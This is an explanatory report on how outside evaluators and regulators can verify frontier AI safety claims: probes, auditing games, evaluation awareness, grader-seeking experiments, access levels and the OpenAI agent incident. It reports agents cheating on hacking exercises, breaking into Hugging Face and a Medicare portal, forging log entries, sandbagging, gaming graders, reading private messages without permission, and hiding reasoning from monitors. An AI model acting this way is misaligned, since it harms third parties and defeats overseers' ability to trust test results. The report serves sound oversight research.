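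One piece of evidence is a linear probe that recognises, from the model's internal activity, when a prompt should trigger a refusal. Another is an intervention in which the developer switches off certain components and shows that refusals become much less frequent. The probe may detect a pattern that merely accompanies refusal, so the intervention tests whether the components help to cause it. The developer would also compare the model before and after safety training, to show that the pattern appeared during that training.

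A verifier would repeat all three analyses inside protected hardware that keeps the weights secret, and would publish the outcome even if the analyses failed. The probe would need an AUROC of at least 0.95 on situations the developer had not used. Switching off the components would have to change the refusal rate by at least 1.5 standard deviations. The comparison would have to show a positive change. The developer could not negotiate lower thresholds.

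Running the analyses on hardware the verifier trusts would help prevent a developer from supplying false evidence. Goyal and colleagues simulated this kind of deception with 1,500 small classifiers. When the auditor sent an input, the developer sometimes reported the response to a different one. An auditor that saw only yes-or-no answers did no better than guessing, however many questions it asked. Access to internal activity made the substitution easier to detect, but detection was still far from certain.

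Seth and Sankarapu think probes and smaller interventions are practical today on models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, but full interventions on models with more than 405 billion are not yet practical in protected hardware. The comparison also needs a copy of the model from before safety training, which companies may be unwilling to share for commercial reasons.

They acknowledge that the pilot may only replace one fragile proxy with another. A probe can give the same result every time and still detect something unrelated to safety, and a developer could train a model to produce whatever internal pattern the verifier expects. They reply that three kinds of evidence are harder to fake than one, and that if the pilot fails, governments should ask developers to support narrower claims.

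This reply is only partly convincing. All three analyses concern the same model, and the verifier would run code written by the developer, so a single mistake could affect all of them, much as Knight and Leveson's programs tended to fail together. The pilot would also reveal little about hidden objectives, because it accepts only claims that a verifier can check on a set of test cases, and refusing to help with weapons is visible behaviour. Its threshold for probes comes from Goldowsky-Dill's results, which later probes have not matched on unfamiliar lies. A better pilot would include some models with planted faults, so that it could also measure the verifier's own error rates.

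### From planted faults to natural ones

Planted faults most resemble faults caused by sabotage, such as those that would result if an employee secretly trained the hospital chatbot to push a particular painkiller. It is less clear what the experiments show about faults that nobody intended, which could arise at any stage of ordinary training.

Natural faults could be harder to find than planted ones. Experimenters usually plant a behaviour with brief extra training, and Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that this changes a small and readable part of a model's internal activity. A fault that developed gradually might be spread more widely. Experimenters must also be able to prove that the fault exists. To show that a model is lying, they need a setting that reveals the truth, so they cannot test lies that no setting exposes. Cooney and colleagues also warn that a capable model might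 recognise a test of a lie detector and lie more obviously than it would elsewhere.

In other ways, natural faults could be easier to find than planted ones. The red team in the sandbagging game trained its models directly to underperform, so the models didn't need to plan it in their written reasoning. A model that decided for itself to sandbag might write the plan down where an auditor could read it. Ordinary training also has no red team choosing tests and distractions to defeat the auditors, although a developer that rewards a model for passing audits could accidentally produce a similar effect.

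Some planted faults may not be the kind of fault they are supposed to represent. A model trained to say that the sky is green might come to believe it, or might repeat the words as a reflex, and in neither case would it be lying. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of models from earlier experiments and found little evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said, so a detector that finds no lie in such a model may be right. Cooney and colleagues also tested two versions of their own models with tasks such as translation into French, where some verb endings depend on the speaker's gender. The better version acted on its supposed belief about gender in 78% of cases, which suggests that the belief was real but imperfect.

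The *AuditBench* results give reason for caution about any single detection rate. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours and differed only in how the researchers had trained them. On the hardest group, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. If a detection rate changes with the way a fault is planted, there is little reason to expect it to hold for faults that nobody planted.

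Failure in these experiments is therefore more informative than success. If an auditor with full access to the weights of a mid-sized open model misses a planted fault, a regulator has good reason to doubt a clean report on a larger model. Finding every planted fault shows only that the method works on faults of that kind. The natural next step would be to try the same methods on models known to have developed hidden objectives by themselves, but Cooney and colleagues point out that researchers lack examples of highly capable models that develop such objectives and lie strategically to conceal them.

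## Tests of frontier models before release

Unlike auditing games, in which somebody planted the fault, tests of a new frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) have no known answer to check the results against. Before release, the developer and a few outside evaluators put the model in situations where it could misbehave. The developer then publishes some of the results in a system card, a report that accompanies the model.

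OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one such test of a model's behaviour. OpenAI gave its models extremely hard hacking exercises and planted an easier target in a nearby system that the models had no permission to attack. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on that system in 55.4% of runs, while its successor, Astra, never did. OpenAI warns that this result does not show Astra would respect every limit in other settings. The strength of the evidence also depends partly on whether Astra knew it was being tested.

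### How often models notice a test

Researchers measure evaluation awareness in two main ways. They can search a model's written reasoning for unprompted remarks that the situation may be a test. They can also show the model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test or from real use, which measures how well the model can tell the two apart.

Awareness can grow during training. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an evaluator that specialises in deception by AI, reported in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* that it rose from 2% to 20.6% over one experimental OpenAI training run. The table gives later figures from the Astra system card, OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), and the AI Security Institute's *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026).

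| Model | Tester and test | Runs with signs of awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | AI Security Institute, chances to sabotage safety research | 36.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, before release | The same | 17.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | Apollo, a test in which high scores have a cost | 52% |
| GPT-5.5 | Apollo, deception and sabotage | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | The same | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI, simulated coding work | 2.8% |
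| GPT-6 Astra | The same | 9.6% |

The rate depends on the test as well as the model, as the two figures for GPT-5.5 show. Within a single test, Astra had a higher rate than the earlier OpenAI models, and its rate in Apollo's tests reached 50.6% at the highest reasoning setting. But newer models do not always have higher rates. The newer Claude model mentioned tests less than half as often as the older one.

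A good test result can be nearly useless if the model is highly aware of being tested. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But Apollo, which had three days for its tests, concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, the OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam has written that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" models when they believe nobody is watching.

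### Noticing a test and behaving differently

Unlike Volkswagen's software, a model may notice a test and not change its behaviour. Apollo checked GPT-5.5 for sandbagging by indicating to it that high scores might lead OpenAI to remove some of its abilities or block its release. The model answered at least 99.6% of the questions correctly in every version of the test. Its reasoning showed signs that it recognised the test in 52% of runs, compared with 0% of runs without the threat. GPT-5.5 didn't sandbag here, but a model that took the threat for fiction had no reason to, so the result is weaker evidence of what it would do if it believed the threat.

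To find out whether awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour, researchers have to alter that awareness and keep everything else the same. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports such an experiment on OpenAI's o3. The researchers edited the model's reasoning partway through a task and counted covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. The rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed remarks about being in a test, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such remarks.

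o3 behaved better when it thought it was in a test. It still misbehaved in 13.2% of runs with its remarks left in, so its awareness of testing hid only part of the problem, but a tester who relied on that figure would have missed almost half of it. The true effect may be larger, because the model may still suspect a test after a remark is deleted.

A model's awareness that it may be in a test can also make it look more dangerous than it is. The AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated hacking exercises where someone seemed to have left the internet connected by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra went outside the exercise and carried out attacks such as inserting malicious code into other people's open-source software, sometimes under invented identities. When the instructions explicitly prohibited internet use, it did this in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often wrote that the environment might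 be simulated, and sometimes correctly pointed out mistakes in the simulation. If it attacks only when it can tell that the targets are fake, the test exaggerates the danger.

The institute has not yet established whether that is true. It adds that in earlier security incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before going out of bounds. A model that excuses its behaviour because it thinks its environment is simulated is dangerous if it is sometimes wrong.

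OpenAI uses the term "oversight gaming" for cases in which a model acts on its thoughts about being graded or monitored in a way that undermines the meaning of a result. OpenAI finds these cases by having another model read the written reasoning. It acknowledges that this method interprets what the model wrote and cannot prove that the thought caused the action. The o3 experiment provides better evidence about causation because the researchers changed the reasoning themselves.

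### One model, several scores

Even when a model never detects that it is being tested, its score can vary with the harness, which supplies its tools, memory and budget. On 3 September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published two results for Astra on ARC-AGI-3, its benchmark of interactive puzzles. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's context during a long task.

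Test results also depend on how many tokens a model can use. When the AI Security Institute raised the limit in its simulated cyberattacks from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still improving at the higher limit. OpenAI therefore advises evaluators to describe such a score as a lower bound on the model's ability.

Testers must also decide what counts as a success. METR, a non-profit evaluator, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.4 at first appeared to have a horizon of about 13 hours. Reviewers then found that it had completed some tasks by exploiting flaws in them or in the scoring, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted cheating, and METR did not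 consider these estimates robust.

These differences make it hard to apply any rule that sets a capability threshold. If a law required extra safeguards for models with a time horizon above 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would fall well below the threshold under one way of counting and well above it under the other two. Treating every case of cheating as a failure favours the developer here, because it gives the model no credit for tasks it might have been able to finish honestly.

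OpenAI had a similar problem in a test of practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Its threshold was 80%, and Astra answered 63.33% of the questions correctly. But Astra had refused many of them, and when OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, the score rose to 90%. OpenAI used the higher score, the more cautious choice. A less cautious company could truthfully report that its model scored below the threshold without mentioning the refusals.

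If a law named the harness, the budget and the scoring method, the regulator could repeat the test and compare models fairly, but a fixed harness would soon fall behind the ones users build. OpenAI recommends a shared harness for comparing models and the strongest credible one for finding out what a model can do. The strongest harness is the better choice for a threshold rule, which depends on what a model can do. A score above the threshold would be enough to bring a model under the rule, but the regulator would need other evidence to exempt a model that scored below it.

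### What written reasoning reveals

Most of the awareness figures come from reading what models write as they work. Models need written reasoning for many difficult tasks, so a model with a complicated plan is likely to write down some of it where a person can read it. This reasoning is especially useful for detecting sandbagging. The auditors of Cedar found that wrong answers look the same whether a model is weak or pretending to be, but the reasoning may show which it is. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* notes that several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper calling this kind of oversight valuable but "fragile".

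The Astra system card suggests that they were right to worry. OpenAI measures how much a model's reasoning reveals by asking a second model questions about what the first one did, such as whether a hint changed its answer, and checking the replies against the truth. In one version, the second model sees the reasoning but none of the actions. Astra's reasoning revealed less than GPT-5.6 Sol's at most reasoning lengths, mainly because Astra wrote less and sometimes wrote nothing. The gap mostly closed when Astra wrote more reasoning.

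The gap did not close in two of the tests. In one, on health questions, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. A regulator who read only the reasoning of a hospital chatbot that behaved this way would conclude that the patient's opinion had made no difference. Astra's final answers did acknowledge the opinion more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's, so they included some of the information missing from the reasoning. Still, a monitor that could see everything generally did worse with Astra than with its predecessor.

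The AI Security Institute found two abilities that could weaken this evidence further. Without writing any reasoning, Astra can solve competition mathematics problems that take a person about 31 minutes, while GPT-5.6 Sol can solve only those that take a person 3.6 minutes. Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, however. It also followed instructions about how to word its reasoning 93% of the time, compared with 48% for the older model. When OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded, but OpenAI saw no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text.

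OpenAI still considers Astra better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, but its *Safety overview* (2026) says the results "underscore the importance" of auditing techniques that go beyond written reasoning. The results also make evaluation awareness harder to track. If the next model mentions being tested half as often, it may be noticing fewer tests or writing down less of what it notices.

### Better aligned, or better at pleasing the grader

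In many tests, the newest models misbehave less than older ones. Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* asks whether the newer models are becoming aligned or "just getting better at doing whatever they believe their grader rewards". A grader is the automated process that scores a model's output. Ordinary tests can't distinguish between the two explanations, because graders usually reward the behaviour that developers want.

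*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model follows its developers' wishes or its grader by changing what it believes about each. The researchers, from Apollo and OpenAI, trained two copies of a model, each on a large collection of invented articles, memos and other documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The first copy should be more honest if the model cares most about what its developers want, and the second should be more honest if it follows the grader.

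The researchers instilled these beliefs through training because a capable model might not believe a claim in a prompt, or might take it for a test. When they stated the grader's preference in the prompt instead, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict as a test and sided with the user.

The main experiment used saved versions of o3 from a run that trained the model only for capability, with no safety training. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but its task then turned out to require that tool.

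| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty therefore depended largely on what it thought would score well. It would have done well on an honesty test with an honest grader, breaking promises in only 9% of runs. The pattern was the same in a second test, where the model could avoid trouble by falsifying reports to a regulator.

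The researchers also tested neutral habits, such as whether a model uses single or double quotation marks in code. On average over 14 tests, o3 sided with the grader more often as training went on, while its choices between the other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little. The increase was clear in two of the four main tests, and results were mixed in the other two.

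To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to please the grader, the user or OpenAI's leadership, and then tried to identify which was which. They mostly succeeded, but the version trained to please users appeared to lean slightly towards the grader in three of four tests. They attribute this to how they trained that version, and they may be right, since its choices favoured users more than the original model's did. Even so, a regulator could not rely on the method alone to judge a single model.

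The study shows that training for capability can produce this tendency and that good scores on ordinary tests would not reveal it. It does not show that any model on sale behaves this way, because the o3 versions had no safety training. Safety training might remove the tendency, or it might only teach the model more precisely what graders reward. Højmark and colleagues think the second outcome is a real danger, because training has nothing to correct in a model that correctly guesses what its grader rewards.

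Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people could lose control of AI, told NPR that there is now "pretty strong evidence" that current systems do not game their tasks for the sake of some very long-term goal. The o3 results are consistent with this, since a model can game each task for a high mark without planning beyond it. Even without such a goal, a chatbot that is careful only when it predicts that somebody will mark its answers would be dangerous for the hospital.

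### Tests built from real work

One response to these problems is to make tests harder to recognise. Souly and colleagues started from Petri, a tool in which one model tests another by playing the user and making up the result of every command. They found that its scenarios were often unrealistic, with suspiciously convenient tools and obviously fake replies. So they copied the tools and message patterns of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, and gave the testing model much stricter guidance.

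To check the result, they took tasks from records of their institute's staff using Claude Code and ran them through the new simulation. They then showed models a real record and a simulated one and asked which was the test. Most models did worse than chance, and the best, the pre-release Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time.

The institute then used the simulation to look for sabotage. It cast four models (Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and the pre-release Opus 4.5) as research assistants inside an AI company and gave them work they might object to, such as reducing a model's tendency to preserve itself. Another model flagged a few runs as sabotage, but people who read a sample of these judged every run in the sample to be a false alarm. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 often refused the work, saying, for example, that a model should not help to train itself. An open refusal is inconvenient,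 but it is not sabotage, because the user can see it.

These scenarios were less realistic, and the models could tell them from ordinary use when asked, mostly because the work was so sensitive. Souly and colleagues argue that this may not matter much, because if a model is equally suspicious when it meets such work in real life, the test still represents how it will behave. The argument is fair, but nobody can check it until companies give models such work. The institute also accepts that it could miss a model that sabotages research only when it is very confident of not being caught, or only after some trigger.

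OpenAI went further by building its test from 54,218 coding tasks that its own staff had given to earlier models. It kept each conversation up to the last turn and had GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra each write a new ending, while another model simulated the computer's responses. A judge asked to pick the real ending from a pair chose Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean that the judge could not tell them apart.

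A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's endings and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's for serious misbehaviour, meaning something a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra found a service's secret key and used it to read Slack messages without asking permission.

Astra had also noticed more often that it was being tested, which might have explained its better conduct. OpenAI therefore looked separately at the tasks where neither model wrote anything suggesting such awareness. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags on these tasks, so the improvement does not depend on awareness it expressed in writing.

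This is better evidence than a staged dilemma because the tasks came from people who wanted the work done. But OpenAI judged misbehaviour from written reasoning, which had become less informative with Astra, so some of the fall in flags could reflect reasoning that reveals less. The flagged behaviour was also mostly overeagerness in everyday engineering, and tasks from OpenAI's own staff may not resemble the work of outside customers. Replaying past work cannot show what a model would do with an opportunity that no earlier user gave it.

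### Signals that the model does not write down

Researchers can also look for signs in a model's internal activity that it is aware of being tested. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview, using probes and a tool that translates internal activity into words. According to Apollo Research, Anthropic found signs of unspoken awareness in 6.5% of cases, while the model mentioned a test in 0.8%, so a search of the written reasoning alone would have missed most of the awareness. Højmark and colleagues cite a similar result for Claude Opus 4.8. An internal monitor found signs that the model was thinking about a grader in about 5% of the training episodes sampled, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading.

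These percentages are uncertain because nobody has an independent record of what a model has detected. Interventions give firmer evidence. When Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns linked to evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. Like the edits to o3's reasoning, this shows that awareness was reducing some misbehaviour.

A regulator could use the same technique on the hospital chatbot by running each test once normally and once with these patterns suppressed. A large difference would show that the normal result was too favourable. No difference would be mildly reassuring, if the researchers had found the right patterns. The regulator could not suppress the patterns through a chat window. Apollo argues that outside evaluators should receive the same tools for suppressing awareness that developers use. Apollo is an outside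 evaluator and would benefit from such a rule, but its argument is sound, because an outsider without those tools can't repeat the developer's most informative test.

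## What outside evaluators have been allowed to inspect

To suppress a model's awareness of being tested, an outside evaluator needs access to the model's internals, which developers have seldom allowed. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that they knew of no case before January 2026 of outsiders using white-box methods on a company's private model. Most evaluators could do little more than question a model for a few days. Since then, investigators have spent six days inside OpenAI, and OpenAI and Anthropic have promised longer stays. Such access can help verify developers' conduct as well as their models' behaviour.

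### Three grades of access

Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers should give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but the code does not define what this means in practice. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels, which combine access to the model, information about it and time to study it. Each level adds to the one before.

| Level | What the evaluator gets | What it can support |
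|---|---|---|
| 1 | Answers and written reasoning, checkpoints, a version without safety training, a list of safeguards, at least 20 working days | That the model has an ability or an obvious weakness |
| 2 | Fine-tuning, the probability the model gives each possible next word, details of the developer's own tests | A better estimate of the most the model can do, and of how well its safeguards resist attack |
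| 3 | The model's internal activity, a breakdown of its training data, full internal test reports, more than 20 working days | A check on the developer's published results, and a better chance of finding hidden behaviour |

Even level 1 gives evaluators more access than a public chat window does. A version of a model without safety training is useful because it rarely refuses requests. Refusals made Astra's score on OpenAI's biology test hard to interpret.

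The probabilities at level 2 help with rare failures, as they did in most of the forecasts by Jones and colleagues. If the hospital chatbot gives a lethal answer once in a million attempts, a regulator without these probabilities would have to ask the same question roughly three million times to have a 95% chance of seeing it. However, each probability covers only one exact wording, and the chatbot might phrase the same advice in many other ways.

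Level 3 would make it harder for a company to report only the best five of twenty tests, because the evaluator could read the internal reports. It would also allow a proper search for a hidden objective, but auditors with this kind of access to open models have still missed planted faults. No level of access would establish that the chatbot never gives lethal advice.

Extensive access of one kind does not make up for a lack of another. Charnock and colleagues point out that a backdoor is very hard to find from outside, even for an evaluator who has all the training data. An evaluator with only a week may not have time to read the extra documents. Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and Apollo had three days to test Astra a year later, both much less than the 20 working days in the lowest level. In so little time, evaluators can run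 their existing tests but can seldom write new ones or work out why a test failed.

Developers have reasons to be careful about what they let evaluators inspect. An evaluator can use a model's probabilities to work out details of its design, such as its size. A dishonest evaluator could use the version without safety training to plan a cyberattack. Even honest evaluators may carry know-how between companies if they work for several. Supervising visitors takes up staff time, and a longer evaluation can delay a release. The model may also change so much in those 20 days that the results no longer describe the version on sale.

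Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks with methods from other industries. Evaluators can work through an interface that keeps the weights on the company's servers, use accounts that expire, and sign confidentiality agreements. The researchers consider level 2 clearly achievable. But these measures protect files better than ideas, because evaluators still remember what they read after their accounts expire.

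### Auditing the company as well as the model

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four "AI Assurance Levels", which grade audits by how much the auditor has to take on trust. At level 1, which they regard as the best of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can mostly draw conclusions only about a particular system. At level 2, the auditor sees more private information, depends less on the company's statements and examines risks across the whole company. At level 4, the auditor could rule out any deception by the company that would change the audit's conclusions.

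Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all frontier developers and level 2 soon for the most advanced, but say that levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. This is unsurprising for level 4, since "the company has not deceived us about anything important" is an absence claim. Some evidence for it could still come from a finite list, such as a record of how the company allocates its computers, in which an auditor might notice a large training run that nobody had mentioned.

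Brundage and colleagues want auditors to interview the company's staff and examine its security, computing hardware and records of safety decisions, because a sound model is only part of a safe system. The hospital chatbot could pass every test and still give lethal advice if an engineer can change its instructions without approval, or if a thief copies the weights and runs them without the dose filter. Testing the model would not reveal either weakness. A model can also do harm inside the company before anyone outside has used it.

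Much of this resembles ordinary compliance checking, so it is easier than establishing what a model would do in an unfamiliar situation. But the results can go out of date within days. Brundage and colleagues therefore want evaluators to state the conditions each conclusion depends on, and the conclusion to lapse when those conditions change. If the company replaced the chatbot's model, for example, the old conclusions about its answers would lapse, but a recent finding about who can approve a release might still hold.

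The paper has 48 authors, including Harack and staff from METR, Apollo and other organisations that evaluate models. Some of them would gain work if governments or companies adopted the proposal, but the argument for looking beyond the model does not depend on who carries out the audit.

### Inspecting a training run

In *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026), Apollo Research argues that outsiders should also examine how a model developed during training. Its concern is scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. A scheming model could pass every test if it misbehaved only when it would not be caught and nobody understood its reasoning well enough to predict when it would misbehave. An earlier checkpoint might have been less skilled at hiding its scheming, or might have written its reasoning more openly. Apollo thinks scheming is probably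 much easier to detect during training than afterwards, but is very uncertain about this.

The simplest inspection is to test a series of checkpoints. The developer can run the evaluator's tests and return the results, but an evaluator who can query each checkpoint directly can follow up on a strange answer. A series can reveal a trend, as the comparison of early and late versions of o3 did. If a worrying tendency appears and then disappears, training may have removed it or may only have taught the model to hide it.

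Testing checkpoints cannot show whether training rewarded the bad behaviour. An evaluator also needs to inspect the training data, including the example answers, the practice tasks and their graders, and records of the model's attempts. Suppose the hospital chatbot favours one manufacturer's painkiller. If it learned this from a few hundred bad examples, the developer can remove them, but the cause is much harder to correct if hundreds of different practice tasks each rewarded the habit slightly. Apollo worries that developers' staff will be under pressure to settle on the explanation with the easier fix.

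Even complete data would leave out the reasons for the developer's decisions. Suppose the chatbot writes "the grader seems to like this brand" halfway through training. The developer might repair the grader and restart from an earlier checkpoint, or it might train the chatbot on examples of more acceptable reasoning, after which the remark disappears. Both responses could produce a model whose written reasoning looks clean, but in the second case that reasoning would be poor evidence. Apollo therefore wants developers to log what they saw and how they responded, and to share the log with reviewers. It concedes that nobody yet knows how much correction of this kind is too much.

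Apollo distinguishes between two kinds of secret that an inspection might expose. Training data and large collections of written reasoning are valuable to a rival mainly in bulk, so a developer can protect them by having evaluators work on the developer's machines and limiting how much data leaves those machines. But a new training method may fit in a sentence, which an evaluator can remember, so network controls can't protect it. Developers usually rely on confidentiality agreements for secrets that short.

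Inspecting data thoroughly tends to expose both kinds, because an evaluator can hardly interpret the records without knowing how training worked. Apollo suggests starting with an old training run, or with the data used between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave very differently. Sharing a log of decisions should be easier, since the developer can remove sensitive details.

Apollo also answers the objection about delay by pointing out that outsiders can examine a training run while it is still going on, whereas tests of a finished model hold up its release. This is a good answer for the inspection itself, though a serious finding could still lead to weeks of retraining. The larger obstacle is that nobody has a proven method for these inspections. Outsiders need access to develop one, but developers have little reason to grant it until a method exists. Apollo, which intends to offer such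 assessments, hopes that small pilots will resolve this problem.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then let three outsiders investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their findings and the terms on which they worked.

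OpenAI first invited the investigators for two days at the end of July. After they raised questions about gaps in the data, it had them back twice in August, for six days in all. They received about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and unedited reasoning, and a copy of the message board the agents had used. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment, but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. The investigators could ask for data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not question the research model behind about 95% of the agents, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted after the attack.

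The agents had been working on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. Each exercise asks an agent to break into a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data as proof. Its creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken into through the specified flaw. Agents with impossible exercises looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but the agents found they could leave messages for each other in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

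METR concludes that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Within hours of setting up the board, they worked out how to generate the flag for any exercise. But they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained by the wrong route. They expected to find records of other ExploitGym runs at Hugging Face, which they hoped would help them fool the scorer. OpenAI had never set up the transcript check, so the agents could have just submitted the flags.

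The evidence about the agents' conduct is strong, because the messages and transcripts support each other. The investigators chose 100 messages at random and looked for the transcripts of the agents that wrote them. They estimated from this sample that they had transcripts for the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. A sample of 100 can't support a much stronger conclusion.

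The later visits improved the investigators' understanding of what had happened. At first, they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the break-in. They thought "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing, was a stage in one of the agents' projects. On their third visit, with nearly 1,200 transcripts selected more broadly, they learned that it was an agent's name and usually referred to an agent that had organised much of the cheating.

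Three people could not read all this. If each transcript contained a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, one person would need about 50 hours to read one and more than 30 working years to read them all. Many were several times longer. The investigators therefore relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that ran about 5% of the agents under investigation. Their analysis ran to well over a thousand pages and contained mistakes that took some time to notice. The assistants also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. When one agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, the assistant's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR found no case of Sol lying in its analysis, but cannot rule it out.

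At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, also contained false entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command while actually running another. The agents' reasoning suggests that they wanted to fool the scorer and were not thinking about human investigators. All the false entries that METR found were small, obvious tests of the technique. More skilful forgeries would be harder to find, so METR cannot rule out that agents tampered with other records.

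The conclusion about motive is less certain than the account of what the agents did. It rests on reasoning that hundreds of agents wrote at the time, which is good evidence of what they were trying to achieve. But the investigators could not rerun the main model with different beliefs about the scorer to see whether it would still attack. They also had no mandate to find out how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI removed some details of how the main model was trained and used. According to The Decoder, METR has said that a full investigation should trace the causes back to training and check whether the developer's remedies would work, which could take weeks or months.

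OpenAI had the right to remove any private information from the report, and limited it to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR could describe the terms of the investigation and say whether OpenAI had removed anything important. It says nothing important is missing except where the report notes it. METR also admits that, while drafting, it kept in mind that the report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. It stands by its conclusions, and its openness is reassuring, but any evaluator who depends on invitations will feel the same pressure.

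OpenAI told the investigators that the main model was for research and not intended for release. An audit limited to products on sale would therefore have missed it. This supports the argument Brundage and colleagues had made seven months earlier that audits should cover the whole company.

### An intrusion that went unnoticed

OpenAI's agents also gained access to a portal for Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people, in June 2026, but OpenAI did not learn of this until August. Hugging Face had already cut the agents off by 13 July, and METR's team arrived at OpenAI on 29 July.

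Nobody can invite investigators to examine an incident that nobody has noticed. METR's investigation was unlikely to reveal the Medicare case, because its terms excluded other targets and any wider pattern of similar incidents. If a regulator had asked OpenAI in July whether its agents had entered a Medicare system, the company could honestly have said it knew of no such case. Before relying on such a statement, a verifier has to check how well the company monitors its agents, as well as whether its staff are telling the truth.

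### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development. An embedded evaluator could also see how a company uses its models internally and whether its monitoring covers all of them.

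On 18 September, the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter that more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations have signed. The Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets out five conditions.

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Independence | Evaluators control what they write, do no other significant business with the company, and take no payment that depends on their findings |
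| Variety | Several organisations with different expertise take part, and may say where they disagree |
| Openness | Evaluators can speak to the board and publish their findings, after a time-limited review to remove sensitive details |
| Protection | The company cannot punish evaluators for unflattering findings, and their funding continues |
| Access | Evaluators see what senior staff doing similar work see, and can talk to employees one to one |

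METR's visit to OpenAI would have met some of these conditions but not others. The investigators took no fee and spoke directly to staff, but senior OpenAI employees could get the data without asking anyone else.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that the developer make specific safety claims, and that evaluators try to confirm or refute them and publish the result. Apollo warns that the arrangement may achieve little if evaluators have too few resources or their findings don't influence the company's decisions.

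Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to make: training did not reward the model for subverting its developers, strong tests found no tendency toward subversion, the model never attempted it during internal use, and the developer would detect reasoning about it.

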